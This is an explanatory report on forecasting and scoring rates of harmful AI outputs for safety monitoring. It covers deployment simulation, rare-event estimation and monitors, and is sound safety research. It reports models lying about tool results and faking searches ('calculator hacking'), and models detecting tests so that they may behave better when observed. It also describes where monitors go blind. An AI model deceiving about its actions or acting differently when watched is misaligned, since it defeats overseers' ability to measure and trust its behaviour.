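# Combining probabilistic forecasts of an AI system's risks and behaviour for safety monitoring

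## What is forecast and how a forecast is scored

An AI system in public use, such as a chatbot or a coding agent, can produce millions of outputs, and a small share of them may do harm, such as a reply that explains how to hurt someone or an action that deletes files nobody asked the agent to touch. Before release, the developer wants to know how often this will happen and, once the system is running, which outputs to stop. Nobody can answer either question with certainty, so the useful answers are probabilities, which can come from several sources. A team can replay old conversations through the new model and count the bad replies, a statistician can extrapolate from last month's incidents, a panel of experts can give its opinion, and a classifier can read each output as it appears. Any such source, human or machine, is a *forecaster*. A *monitor* is a forecaster that reads outputs one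 at a time and gives each a probability of being harmful.

Forecasters can disagree by factors of ten or a hundred, but a developer deciding whether to release or block something needs one number. The methods for producing it come mostly from statistics, weather forecasting and the theory of online learning. They combine the forecasts into some kind of weighted average (*pooling*) and adjust the weights as outcomes arrive. These adjustments require *verification*, which means finding out afterwards whether the harmful behaviour occurred. Each finding is a *label*, and the person or AI model that supplies it is a *grader*.

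Usually only some outputs get a label. For example, IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that OpenAI uses a model to read each internal coding agent session after it ends and send suspicious ones to human reviewers. Under this design, sessions that the model doesn't flag get no human label.

### Two targets

A forecast can be about the traffic as a whole or about a single output. A *rate forecast* is a predicted frequency across the traffic, such as 10 harmful outputs per 100,000. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues made rate forecasts for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 20 categories of misbehaviour and finalised them before looking at the production counts. A monitor instead estimates the probability that a particular output is harmful. *ProbGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that does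 this before the reply is complete, using the probabilities that the language model gives to possible continuations.

A forecast can be accurate about the overall rate of harmful outputs but useless for deciding which ones to block. If 10 of 100,000 outputs are harmful, a forecaster who gives every output a 1 in 10,000 probability of being harmful has the rate exactly right. But because every output has the same probability, any threshold would block all of them or none.

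Conversely, a monitor can be good at finding harmful outputs but bad at estimating how common they are. *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023) uses the example of a classifier that recognises 98% of rooftops with solar panels and 97% of rooftops without them. Suppose a monitor had the same accuracy on 100,000 outputs, 10 of them harmful. It would catch nearly all of the harmful ones and wrongly flag about 3,000 of the others. Reviewers could find almost all the harm by reading 3% of the traffic, but 3,010 flags per 100,000 outputs is about three hundred times the true rate of harm. The developer could subtract the false alarms, but would need to know the 3% false alarm rate to within roughly 0.005 percentage points to get the rate of harm right to a factor of two.

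Errors can also cancel. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020) gives an example where an imperfect classifier counts exactly the right number of positives because it has as many misses as false alarms. With the accuracies above, this happens only when 60% of all outputs are harmful.

### Calibration, sharpness and log odds

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events it gives a 20% probability happen 20% of the time, and likewise for every other probability it uses. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, write this as a condition on the event's frequency given the forecast. Calibration is a property of many forecasts together, so we learn almost nothing about a forecaster from one forecast of 1 in 10,000 followed by one harmless output.

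Calibration is not enough. The forecaster who gave 1 in 10,000 to everything was perfectly calibrated but lacked *sharpness*, which is how far forecasts depart from the base rate (the overall frequency of the event). Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, point out that sharpness depends only on the forecasts, whereas calibration also depends on the outcomes. They advise making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration. Judged on sharpness alone, a monitor that gave 99% to outputs picked at random would count as excellent.

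Definitions of sharpness vary a little, and the difference matters for rare events. *Forecast verification*, a guide by meteorologists, describes sharpness in one place as a tendency to forecast probabilities near 0 or 1. By that definition, a constant forecast of the base rate would count as sharp whenever the base rate is close to 0. This report uses the definition in *Attributes of Forecast Quality*, which measures how far forecasts are from the base rate.

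Very small probabilities are easier to work with as log odds. The *odds* of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the *log odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds. Independent pieces of evidence add in log odds. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives the example of a disease with an incidence of 0.1% and a test that comes up positive ten times as often in people who have the disease as in people who don't. A positive result multiplies the odds by ten, from 1:999 to 10:999, so the probability rises to about 1%. In log odds, the positive result adds ln 10, or about 2.30.

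In the running example, three forecasters assess the same AI system. A puts the chance of a harmful output at 1 in 100,000, B at 1 in 10,000 and C at 1 in 1,000. As plain probabilities, A and B look nearly identical and C stands apart. Their log odds are evenly spaced, at −11.51, −9.21 and −6.91, and each gap equals the effect of one piece of evidence as strong as Neyman's test.

### Log loss and the Brier score

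A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a penalty. Let q be the forecast probability of harm, and let y be 1 if the output was harmful and 0 if it was not. The two most common rules are

log loss = −y ln q − (1 − y) ln(1 − q)

Brier score = (q − y)²

Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened, and the Brier score is the squared error of the forecast probability. Lower scores are better for both.

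Some plausible scoring rules reward dishonest forecasts. Neyman's example is a rule that pays a weather forecaster the probability she gave to the weather that occurred. If she believes the chances are 70% sun, 20% cloud and 10% rain, she expects to earn 0.54 by reporting those probabilities and 0.70 by claiming to be certain of sun. When a harm is rare, the same rule rewards forecasting that it will never happen. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, a forecaster who reports that rate earns 0.9998 on average, and one who always forecasts zero earns 0.9999.

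A *proper scoring rule* removes this incentive. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define it as one under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the distribution she believes in. The proof that log loss is proper for a yes-or-no outcome is short. Let p, strictly between 0 and 1, be the forecaster's true belief. Her expected loss from reporting q is

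L(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

and its derivative is

L′(q) = −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q) = (q − p) / (q(1 − q)).

The denominator is always positive, so as q increases, the expected loss falls until q = p and then rises, which makes q = p its only minimum. For the Brier score, the expected loss is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is also smallest at q = p. Both results hold for any yes-or-no event.

A single average score can fail to show what is wrong with a forecaster. Dimitriadis and colleagues split the score into a penalty for miscalibration, a credit for discrimination (telling events from non-events) and a term for how uncertain the events were. In their solar-flare forecasts from 2016 and 2017, a Korean service had a better (lower) Brier score than one from Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193. But miscalibration accounted for 0.034 of the Dublin score and only 0.007 of the Korean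 one. Without it, Dublin would have the better score, at about 0.16 against 0.18. This matters when combining forecasters because recalibration on past outcomes can often repair miscalibration but cannot add information that a forecaster never had.

### Why rare events need care

The same forecast scores best under every proper scoring rule, but the penalty for other forecasts depends on the rule. The table shows total penalties over 100,000 outputs, 10 of them harmful, for forecasters who give every output the same probability of being harmful.

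| Forecast | Brier score, total | Log loss, total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0000 | infinite |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10.0000 | 138.3 |
| A: 1 in 100,000 | 9.9998 | 116.1 |
| B: 1 in 10,000 (the true rate) | 9.9990 | 102.1 |
| C: 1 in 1,000 | 10.0800 | 169.1 |

The forecast of 1 in 1,000,000 is a hundred times too low, but its Brier score differs from B's by only one part in ten thousand, while their log losses differ by 35%. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021), which deals with events about as rare as these, explains that the Brier score depends on the absolute difference between forecasts and log loss on the relative one. It also shows that a forecast of zero gets a better Brier score than any forecast above twice the true rate. Zero beats C in the table, so a developer choosing between those two by Brier score would pick the forecaster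 who says harm cannot happen.

Calibration error, which AI papers often report alongside the Brier score, has a similar weakness. The usual version sorts forecasts into bins and compares the average forecast in each bin with the observed frequency. With bins 0.1 wide, A, B and C all fall in the lowest bin, and none can have an error above 0.001.

Log loss punishes overconfidence harshly when forecasts are near zero, but for moderate errors it penalises overestimates more than underestimates. A is too low by a factor of ten and C is too high by the same factor, yet A's loss is only 14 higher than B's, while C's is 67 higher. A developer who is more worried about underestimates than false alarms needs a different score, and choosing one is part of deciding how to set alarms.

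Log loss also gives more weight to common behaviours than to rare ones. Williams and colleagues' largest relative error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, a factor of 21. For fabricated facts they forecast 127.2 and found 322.3, a factor of 2.5. Compared with a perfect forecast, the first error adds about 73 units of log loss per 100,000 replies and the second about 105. The average log loss over categories can therefore look acceptable even when the forecast for a rare category is badly wrong. Williams and colleagues use log loss for their formal tests but report most other results as the ratio between forecast and outcome, which is easier to read but, they say, not well suited to statistical testing.

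Comparing forecasts of rare harms also takes many labels. On a harmless output A, B and C lose 0.00001, 0.0001 and 0.001, and on a harmful one they lose 11.5, 9.2 and 6.9, so nearly all of the difference between A's and B's scores comes from a few harmful outputs. Suppose graders check 10,000 randomly chosen outputs and find no harm. The chance of that would be about 1 in 22,000 if C were right, so C can be rejected. It would be 90% if A were right and 37% if B were, which favours A by only about 2.5 to 1. Serafini and colleagues found the same difficulty when they compared forecasts of 1 in 1,000 and a third of that over 10,000 observations. Their confidence intervals favoured the higher forecast only after more than 12 events, although only 10 would be expected if that forecast were right.

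### Forecasts of exactly zero

If a forecaster gives probability zero to something that then happens, the log loss is infinite, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The average then stays infinite however good the later forecasts are. This is why the Korean flare forecasts had an infinite log loss despite a respectable Brier score. The economist Reinhard Selten, whom Dimitriadis and colleagues quote, rejected log loss partly on these grounds, objecting to the idea that "small differences between small probabilities should be taken very seriously".

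In safety monitoring, the difference between very small probabilities does seem to matter. If a system produces ten million outputs a day, a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm per output means a thousand harmful outputs a day, while 1 in 1,000,000 means ten. Neyman recommends log loss when the person asking cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities. Selten's complaint is stronger against the infinite penalty log loss gives when an event forecast at zero happens, especially if the zero came from a small sample and wasn't meant as a claim that the event was impossible.

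Such zeros are common. A team that replays 100,000 conversations and sees no harmful reply has an observed rate of 0. Williams and colleagues avoid the problem with *Jeffreys smoothing*. If K of N outputs were harmful, the forecast is

(K + 1/2) / (N + 1)

which amounts to adding half an imaginary harmful output and half a harmless one. Formally, it is the average of what one should believe about the rate after seeing the data, starting from a standard neutral prior, the Beta(1/2, 1/2) distribution. Zero cases in 100,000 become about 1 in 200,000, and 10 cases become 10.5 per 100,000, so the correction matters only where counts are tiny. The older Laplace rule, (K + 1)/(N + 2), adds twice as much.

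With smoothing, zero cases in 1,000 outputs give a forecast of about 1 in 2,000. This is five times B's forecast, but it reflects the small sample, not any observed harm. The smoothing formula also needs a count, and many forecasts are not based on one. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies methods that search for inputs leading to an extremely rare output. These methods often find none and return a probability of zero, so the paper proposes a proper score that stays finite for such forecasts. For a monitor, the operator can set a minimum probability instead.

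A monitor can have a poor log loss without ever giving a probability of exactly zero to something that happens. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports both scores for eleven AI monitors, averaged over seven safety benchmarks. Llama-Guard 4 has a Brier score of 0.127, between ShieldGemma 9B at 0.119 and the smallest Qwen3Guard at 0.136, but its log loss is 1.69, compared with 0.40 and 0.52 for the other two. This is probably because Llama-Guard 4 was almost certain and wrong in some cases. A forecaster who gave 50% to every item would have a worse Brier score than Llama-Guard 4 (0.25, about twice as high) but a better log loss (0.69, less than half as high).

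## Sources of forecasts about a deployed AI system

The easiest forecast for a new model comes from the previous model's record. If the current version makes up facts in 268 of every 100,000 replies, the developer can assume that the next version will do so at the same rate. This takes no extra work once the developer is tracking the rate, but it misses any change that comes with the new model, which is what the developer most wants to know about before release. The other sources are meant to predict such changes, but each relies on an assumption that may be false.

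### Replaying past conversations

*Deployment simulation*, the method behind OpenAI's GPT-5.4 forecasts, tests a new model on real conversations before release. Williams and colleagues randomly sample recent conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. A grader (GPT-5 Thinking, with a fixed prompt for each kind of misbehaviour) checks the replies, and the share it marks as bad is the forecast. After release, the same grader checks the new model's real replies, and the share it marks as bad is the outcome.

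The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It left out business accounts, coding agents, developers' own applications and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts are for ordinary ChatGPT use. Eleven of the 20 categories covered content such as hate or help with violence. The other nine mostly covered deceptive or unhelpful conduct, such as lying about what a tool returned.

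The method assumes that people will write to the new model much as they wrote to the old one, and that the simulated setting works like the real one. It also simulates only one reply, although simulating several turns brought no clear improvement in early experiments. Because the same grader produces both the forecast and the outcome, comparing them shows how well the simulation predicts that grader's count. If the grader never detected some kind of harm, the forecast and the outcome for that harm would both be zero, and the forecast would look perfect.

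The forecasts were usually close. OpenAI's announcement of the method, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. For a true rate of 10 per 100,000, a forecast off by that factor would be 15 or about 6.7 per 100,000. The worst errors were about ten times larger.

A simpler test is whether the simulation correctly predicts if a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with *Challenging Prompts*, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave and that OpenAI already uses in its safety reports. Over three releases, 13 of the rates that both methods covered changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right for 12 of them and Challenging Prompts for 7. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were on extremist content, where every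 model scored zero, so the test could not show any change.

Only four of those 13 cases come from the GPT-5.4 forecasts, which the team finalized before looking at the outcomes. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in all four, and Challenging Prompts did so in two. The other nine cases are reconstructions of earlier releases. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right about 8 and Challenging Prompts about 9, though the direction of a small change matters less.

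The old model's record was harder to beat. The simulation had a lower log loss than that record in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher, and a test gave no evidence of improvement (p = 0.66). A few categories determined this result. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2's observed rate | Simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's observed rate |
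|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which a forecast based on the old rate could not have done. It also predicted that fabricated facts and calculator hacking would decrease, but both increased. The simulation would have been more accurate on average if fabricated facts had been excluded, so 20 categories are too few to settle which forecast is better overall.

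The simulation was closer than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Williams and colleagues reasonably point out that the large changes matter most. But developers have a reason to combine the two forecasts, because they can't know before release which categories will change that much and so can't choose the better forecast for each one.

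### Where the simulation went wrong

To find the source of the errors, the team also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The model and the conversations were the same as in production, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulated environment. The environment was the main cause of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5, compared with 21 for calculator hacking. The team suspects that it generated the replies with different software from that used to serve real users, and has since fixed this.

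Tools are a harder problem because a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one session, and a developer can't let an untested agent act on live systems. Williams and colleagues instead had another AI model simulate the tools, using about 120,000 sessions from OpenAI's own staff. They then showed a third model pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. At first it picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing, once the model simulating the tools had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

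People outside OpenAI, who don't have its private conversations, can replay public ones instead. Forecasts made with WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is a fairly small loss of accuracy for data so old, although the test covered only chats with OpenAI's models.

A replay can also reveal misbehaviour that nobody had thought to count. Williams and colleagues found that an automated search of simulated GPT-5.1 replies would have exposed calculator hacking before the model's release, though this is only one fairly common behaviour, found in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, the search of real traffic found nothing new. If the search catches everything that appears at least ten times, this rules out new misbehaviour more common than about 1 in 35,000.

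### Corrections to the forecasts

OpenAI's announcement correctly describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered but omits some of their history. The team registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April, after release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Some of the work behind the second set came too late to inform the release.

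After seeing the outcomes, the team found two mistakes in the comparison figures, both of which had made the simulation look better. It had miscalculated the forecasts from Challenging Prompts and copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The table shows how often the simulation had the lower log loss at each stage, with the p-value for its average advantage.

| Stage | Against the old rate | Against Challenging Prompts |
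|---|---|---|
| First forecasts, 6 March | 11 of 20, p = 0.64 | 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
| Revised forecasts, 20 April | 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| After both corrections | 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

The last p-value is just under the usual threshold of 0.05, but Williams and colleagues say it should not count as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the results. The simulation probably predicts harmful content better than Challenging Prompts, but the evidence is weaker than the April figures suggested, and the forecasts that existed before release did not clearly show this advantage.

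### Whether the model can tell that it is a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users, so forecasts of misbehaviour based on that test would be too low. Replayed conversations are less likely to look like tests because people wrote them for their own purposes. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as tests or real use, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. For conventional safety and ability tests, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%, largely because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions.

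The team also looked for signs of suspicion in GPT-5.2's written reasoning. The reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones, but in 26.8% of tests designed to reveal scheming. It discussed oversight or grading of the model in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.076% of simulated ones, and 62% to 76% of tests in the two groups of alignment tests. These results are encouraging, but a model could detect a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

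Replay cannot reliably find very rare behaviour. OpenAI says that, at the scale it used, the method can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million replies has about a 10% chance of appearing at least once in a million replays.

### Extrapolating from a small test

A test can help forecast a harm that never occurred in it, because some queries come closer to causing the harm than others. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query may get a refusal 9,999 times and dangerous instructions once. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a query produces a particular behaviour the query's *elicitation probability*. They measure it for each query in a small test and use the highest values to forecast the risk from a much larger number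 of queries.

Let p be the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. A test of 1,000 queries gives a value of p for n = 100 and a rough one for n = 1,000, but none for n = 100,000. To get that far, Jones and colleagues convert each p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and assume that, among the riskiest queries, the scores follow a straight line,

ln(1/n) = aψ + b

with a negative slope a. The assumption comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as the worst flood in a century. It holds for one of the three shapes that the far end of a distribution can take, known as the Gumbel type. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

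Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. On a straight line, each tenfold increase in n multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here 4/6. The exponent therefore falls from 4 to 2.67 for one query in 10,000, and to 1.78 for one in 100,000. The forecast is that one query in 100,000 will elicit the behaviour about once in 60 attempts, although hardly any query in the test had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so.

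The example also shows how fragile this extrapolation can be. If the value for one query in 1,000 had been 10⁻⁵, the forecast for one in 100,000 would have been about 1 in 3,000 instead of 1 in 60. A line fitted to ten points is steadier than one fitted to two, but Jones and colleagues still list sensitivity to the particular test set as a limitation.

The elicitation probabilities also give the chance of at least one harmful output, if each of n queries gets one reply:

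1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If each of 100,000 queries has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a given event, the probability of at least one occurrence is about 63%. A deployment can therefore be dangerous even when the risk from each query is very low. Forecasting this probability is more useful than forecasting the event's rate when even one occurrence would be a disaster.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had an AI model write 100,000 requests for instructions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from up to 1,000 requests and checked them against up to 90,000 others. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for the riskiest request were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all settings, 72% were that close, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), so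 some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fitted one bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low, and so falsely reassuring, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

Most of these experiments measured the probability that the model would output one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information, because a model can compute that in a single step. A real user could get the same information in many other wordings. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies and searched them for a keyword. The method predicted correctly 75% of the time whether some query would succeed in more than half of attempts.

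The main assumption is that the test queries and the later ones come from the same source. They did in these experiments, because the "deployment" was the rest of the AI-written requests. But real attackers change their approach when a request fails, and ordinary users find new uses for a system. Jones and colleagues did not test either case, or any extrapolation larger than a thousandfold.

### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

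Extrapolation needs elicitation probabilities, and small ones are expensive to measure. To see a 1 in 100 million reply once, a tester would have to generate about 100 million replies. *Importance sampling* reduces the cost by sampling from an altered model that misbehaves more often, and then correcting for the alteration. If the tester draws k replies from the altered model, the estimate is

(1/k) × the sum, over the harmful replies, of p(x)/q(x)

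where p(x) is the probability that the original model gives to reply x and q(x) is the probability that the altered model gives to it. Anyone with access to both models can calculate these two numbers for any text.

Suppose a model has two harmful replies to some query, one with probability 0.00008 and the other with probability 0.00002. The true risk is 1 in 10,000, and 100 ordinary samples would contain no harmful reply 99% of the time. Now suppose the altered model gives each of these replies 20% of the time. In 100 samples from the altered model, each should appear about 20 times. Each appearance of the first counts as 0.00008/0.2 = 0.0004 of a harmful reply, and each appearance of the second counts as 0.00002/0.2 = 0.0001. The total is 0.01, and dividing by 100 samples gives 0.0001, the true risk. The typical error of this estimate is about 15%, and ordinary sampling would need more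 than 400,000 replies to be as accurate.

The estimate can mislead when the altered model rarely produces some kind of harm. If a third harmful reply has probability 1 in 10,000 in the original model but only 1 in a million in the altered one, the true risk becomes 1 in 5,000. Nearly every run of 100 samples will still give an estimate near 1 in 10,000. In the rare run where the third reply appears, it counts as 100 harmful replies, and the estimate is about 1. The estimates would average to the true risk over endless runs, but someone with only one run can't rely on that.

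Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set out the problem for language models and tested several solutions. Their models had only one to four layers, and the rare event was a random input making one particular token (a word or piece of a word) the model's top choice. They found the true probabilities, between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, by running 4.3 billion inputs. They then limited each method to the compute needed for 65,536 runs. The best methods used importance sampling, which searches for inputs that favour the token and then corrects the estimate for that selection.

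Such a search has to find at least one input that works, which may be impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a code designed so that nobody can work backwards from it to an input that produces it. The probability of a given code is still easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried extrapolating from the model's internal numbers (its *activations*) without looking for an input. This did worse than importance sampling but better than ordinary sampling.

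Parulekar and Liu, working with the same small models, replace the search over inputs with *multilevel splitting* because such searches often return zero. Multilevel splitting breaks one very rare event into a series of more common ones. If a tenth of cases pass the first threshold, a tenth of those pass the second, and so on for five thresholds, the final event has a probability of 1 in 100,000, but no step requires finding anything rarer than 1 in 10. They apply this method to activations and fit a distribution to describe which activations are typical.

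The resulting estimates were less biased than those from Wu and Hilton's activation method, which were too high, but they varied more from token to token. Which method scores better depends on how heavily the score penalises underestimates. A basic weakness of working with activations is that the sampler may reach a state that no actual text would produce. The ground-truth probabilities are also uncertain for very rare events. An event with a probability of 1 in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so the standard error is nearly half the estimate.

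In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) moved from single tokens to whole replies by models that people use. They estimated how often a model would give a harmful answer to a fixed query. They altered the model by adding a vector to its activations that makes refusals less likely, and tuned the vector's strength to keep the altered model close to the original. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies. This reduction is much smaller than in the example above, presumably because real harmful replies take many forms and the corrections for them vary widely.

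Their results also show that testing a single answer per query can miss harmful behaviour. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, it complied with 1.6% of them. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it complied at least once with 74%. Small changes in wording also mattered. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about one in a million, but a harmless-looking paraphrase raised it to 19%. An accurate probability for one query is therefore a poor forecast for a whole deployment, where people will phrase the same request in many ways.

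Angell and colleagues' method requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders don't have for the leading commercial systems. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RareTrap, a method that requires only sending prompts and reading the answers. RareTrap uses a small open model to turn random numbers into prompts, and applies multilevel splitting to those numbers. The paper uses it mainly to measure how often a model's output reaches 20,000 tokens, which wastes computing power.

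For example, in a run on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the longest tenth of the first 1,000 answers had at least 878 tokens. The prompts that produced those answers served as starting points for a second set, whose longest tenth had at least 1,719 tokens. The longest tenth of the third set had at least 8,118, and 33.5% of the answers in the fourth reached 20,000. The estimated probability that an answer reaches 20,000 tokens is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000, based on 3,700 prompts. For GPT-5.4 at its highest effort, the estimate was about 1 in 76.

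These figures describe how the models respond to artificial prompts that few users would write. When Eshra and colleagues used a different small model to generate the prompts, some estimates changed by a factor of up to 100. They present their results as reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how common the behaviour is in deployment. The same caution applies to the other estimators here, since none of the four studies checked its probabilities against live traffic.

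### Expert panels and risk models

Some forecasts concern events beyond the model's outputs. Whether an AI system contributes to a major cyberattack depends on how many people attempt one, how much the system helps them and how well the target defends itself. Replaying conversations cannot measure all of this, so these forecasts have to rely partly on expert judgement.

The Delphi method is a common way to collect expert judgements. Each expert privately gives an estimate with reasons, an organiser sends everyone an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their estimates over one or more further rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague or to change one's mind. The rounds let experts share important facts that others may not know, though they can also lead people to agree without good reason.

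A structured risk model breaks a risk into the steps that lead to harm. SaferAI, a French non-profit, builds such models for cyberattacks that use AI. It gets estimates for the steps from human experts and from language models playing the part of experts. Suppose a group has a 10% chance of attempting an attack in a given year, a 20% chance of getting useful help from the AI system if it tries, and a 5% chance of succeeding with that help. The chance that it carries out a successful AI-assisted attack that year is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 1 in 1,000.

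Breaking up the question makes disagreements easier to locate. For example, two experts may agree on everything except how much the AI system helps. But multiplying the estimates also multiplies their errors. If each of the three numbers is typically off by a factor of three and the errors are independent, the result is typically off by a factor of nearly seven. If all three err in the same direction, it is off by a factor of 27. The model also omits any route to harm that its builders did not think of.

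Panels of AI models can go through the same rounds at little cost, so an organiser can repeat them for every step and every new release. But copies of one model, or models with similar training, may make the same mistakes, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. An organiser can at least ask the same question in different words to see whether the answers change, and include some questions whose answers are known.

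An expert panel's forecast of a rare catastrophe is harder to check than its forecasts of intermediate steps, such as how many known attacks involved an AI system. If one panel gives a catastrophe a 1 in 1,000 chance per year, another gives it 1 in 10,000, and nothing happens for ten years, the two forecasts look almost equally good. Expert forecasts of rare catastrophes therefore can't build a track record as quickly as deployment simulation, where the team could check its 20 blind forecasts for GPT-5.4 within two months of the release.

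### Monitors that score single outputs

The sources described so far estimate how much harm to expect, but deciding which reply to block requires a monitor. A monitor may be a small classifier trained on labelled examples or a general language model instructed to look for a particular problem. Some monitors use only the reply, and others also use the model's reasoning.

Reading the model's reasoning seems likely to help detect deception, since the reply alone may look innocent, but the evidence from deployment simulation is thin. When Williams and colleagues replayed public conversations, the average error for the misalignment categories was a factor of 2.5 if the grader could read the model's reasoning and 3.1 if it couldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Any benefit would also shrink if future models reasoned less openly.

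A monitor's score may not be a calibrated probability, even if it lies between 0 and 1. For example, the classifier that Angell and colleagues used gives each reply one of five scores from 0 to 1, and they count a reply as harmful if it scores 0.75 or more. To check whether these scores are calibrated, someone has to label a sample of replies at each score and compare the fraction that are harmful with the score.

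Whether a monitor is calibrated also depends on where the sample came from. Suppose a monitor is perfectly calibrated on a test set in which half the replies are harmful, and it gives a reply a 90% probability of being harmful, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 1 in 10,000 replies is harmful in real use, the odds must be divided by 9,999, which lowers the probability to about 1 in 1,100. This correction subtracts about 9.21 from the natural log odds of every forecast. It works only if the harmful replies in the test are typical of harmful replies in real use, and the harmless replies are typical of harmless ones.

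When GPT-5.2 tried to recognise tests, it caught almost every conventional one. But if 1 in 1,000 conversations in ordinary use were tests, only about 1 in 55 of its flags would be correct. Many of its false alarms came from users who were informally trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

Monitors have a major advantage over the other sources because each of their forecasts concerns an output that already exists, so a grader can check it immediately. Monitors are also part of the other methods, since deployment simulation and the estimates of Angell and colleagues both rely on an AI grader to identify harm. Forecasts based on that grader's results will not include any harm it misses.

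The table compares what each source forecasts, what it assumes, how it tends to fail and how soon anyone can check its forecasts. The timing in the first two rows follows the GPT-5.4 study, which counted outcomes from 7 to 21 days after release.

| Source | Target | Main assumption | Typical failure | Earliest check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model's rate | Rate of a known behaviour | The new model behaves like the old one | Misses changes that come with the new model | About three weeks after release |
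| Deployment simulation | Rate of each behaviour in coming traffic | Users and tools act as they do in the replay | Large errors where the simulated setting differs from the real one; blind to very rare behaviour | About three weeks after release |
| Extreme-value extrapolation | Riskiest query, or any occurrence at all, among many queries | Later queries resemble the test, and the riskiest follow the fitted line | A few queries sway the forecast; users adapt | When traffic reaches the forecast volume |
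| Importance sampling and splitting | Probability of a rare output for one query or a chosen set of inputs | The method reaches every important route to the output | Returns zero, or misses one kind of harm | Before release, by mass sampling, unless the output is too rare |
| Expert panel or risk model | Harm in the wider world | The steps are complete and the experts well informed | Errors multiply across steps; experts share mistakes | Months or years; sometimes never |
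| Monitor | Harm in a single output | Real outputs resemble the labelled examples | Confident mistakes; mostly false alarms when harm is rare | As soon as a grader labels the output |

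## Rules for pooling several probabilities into one

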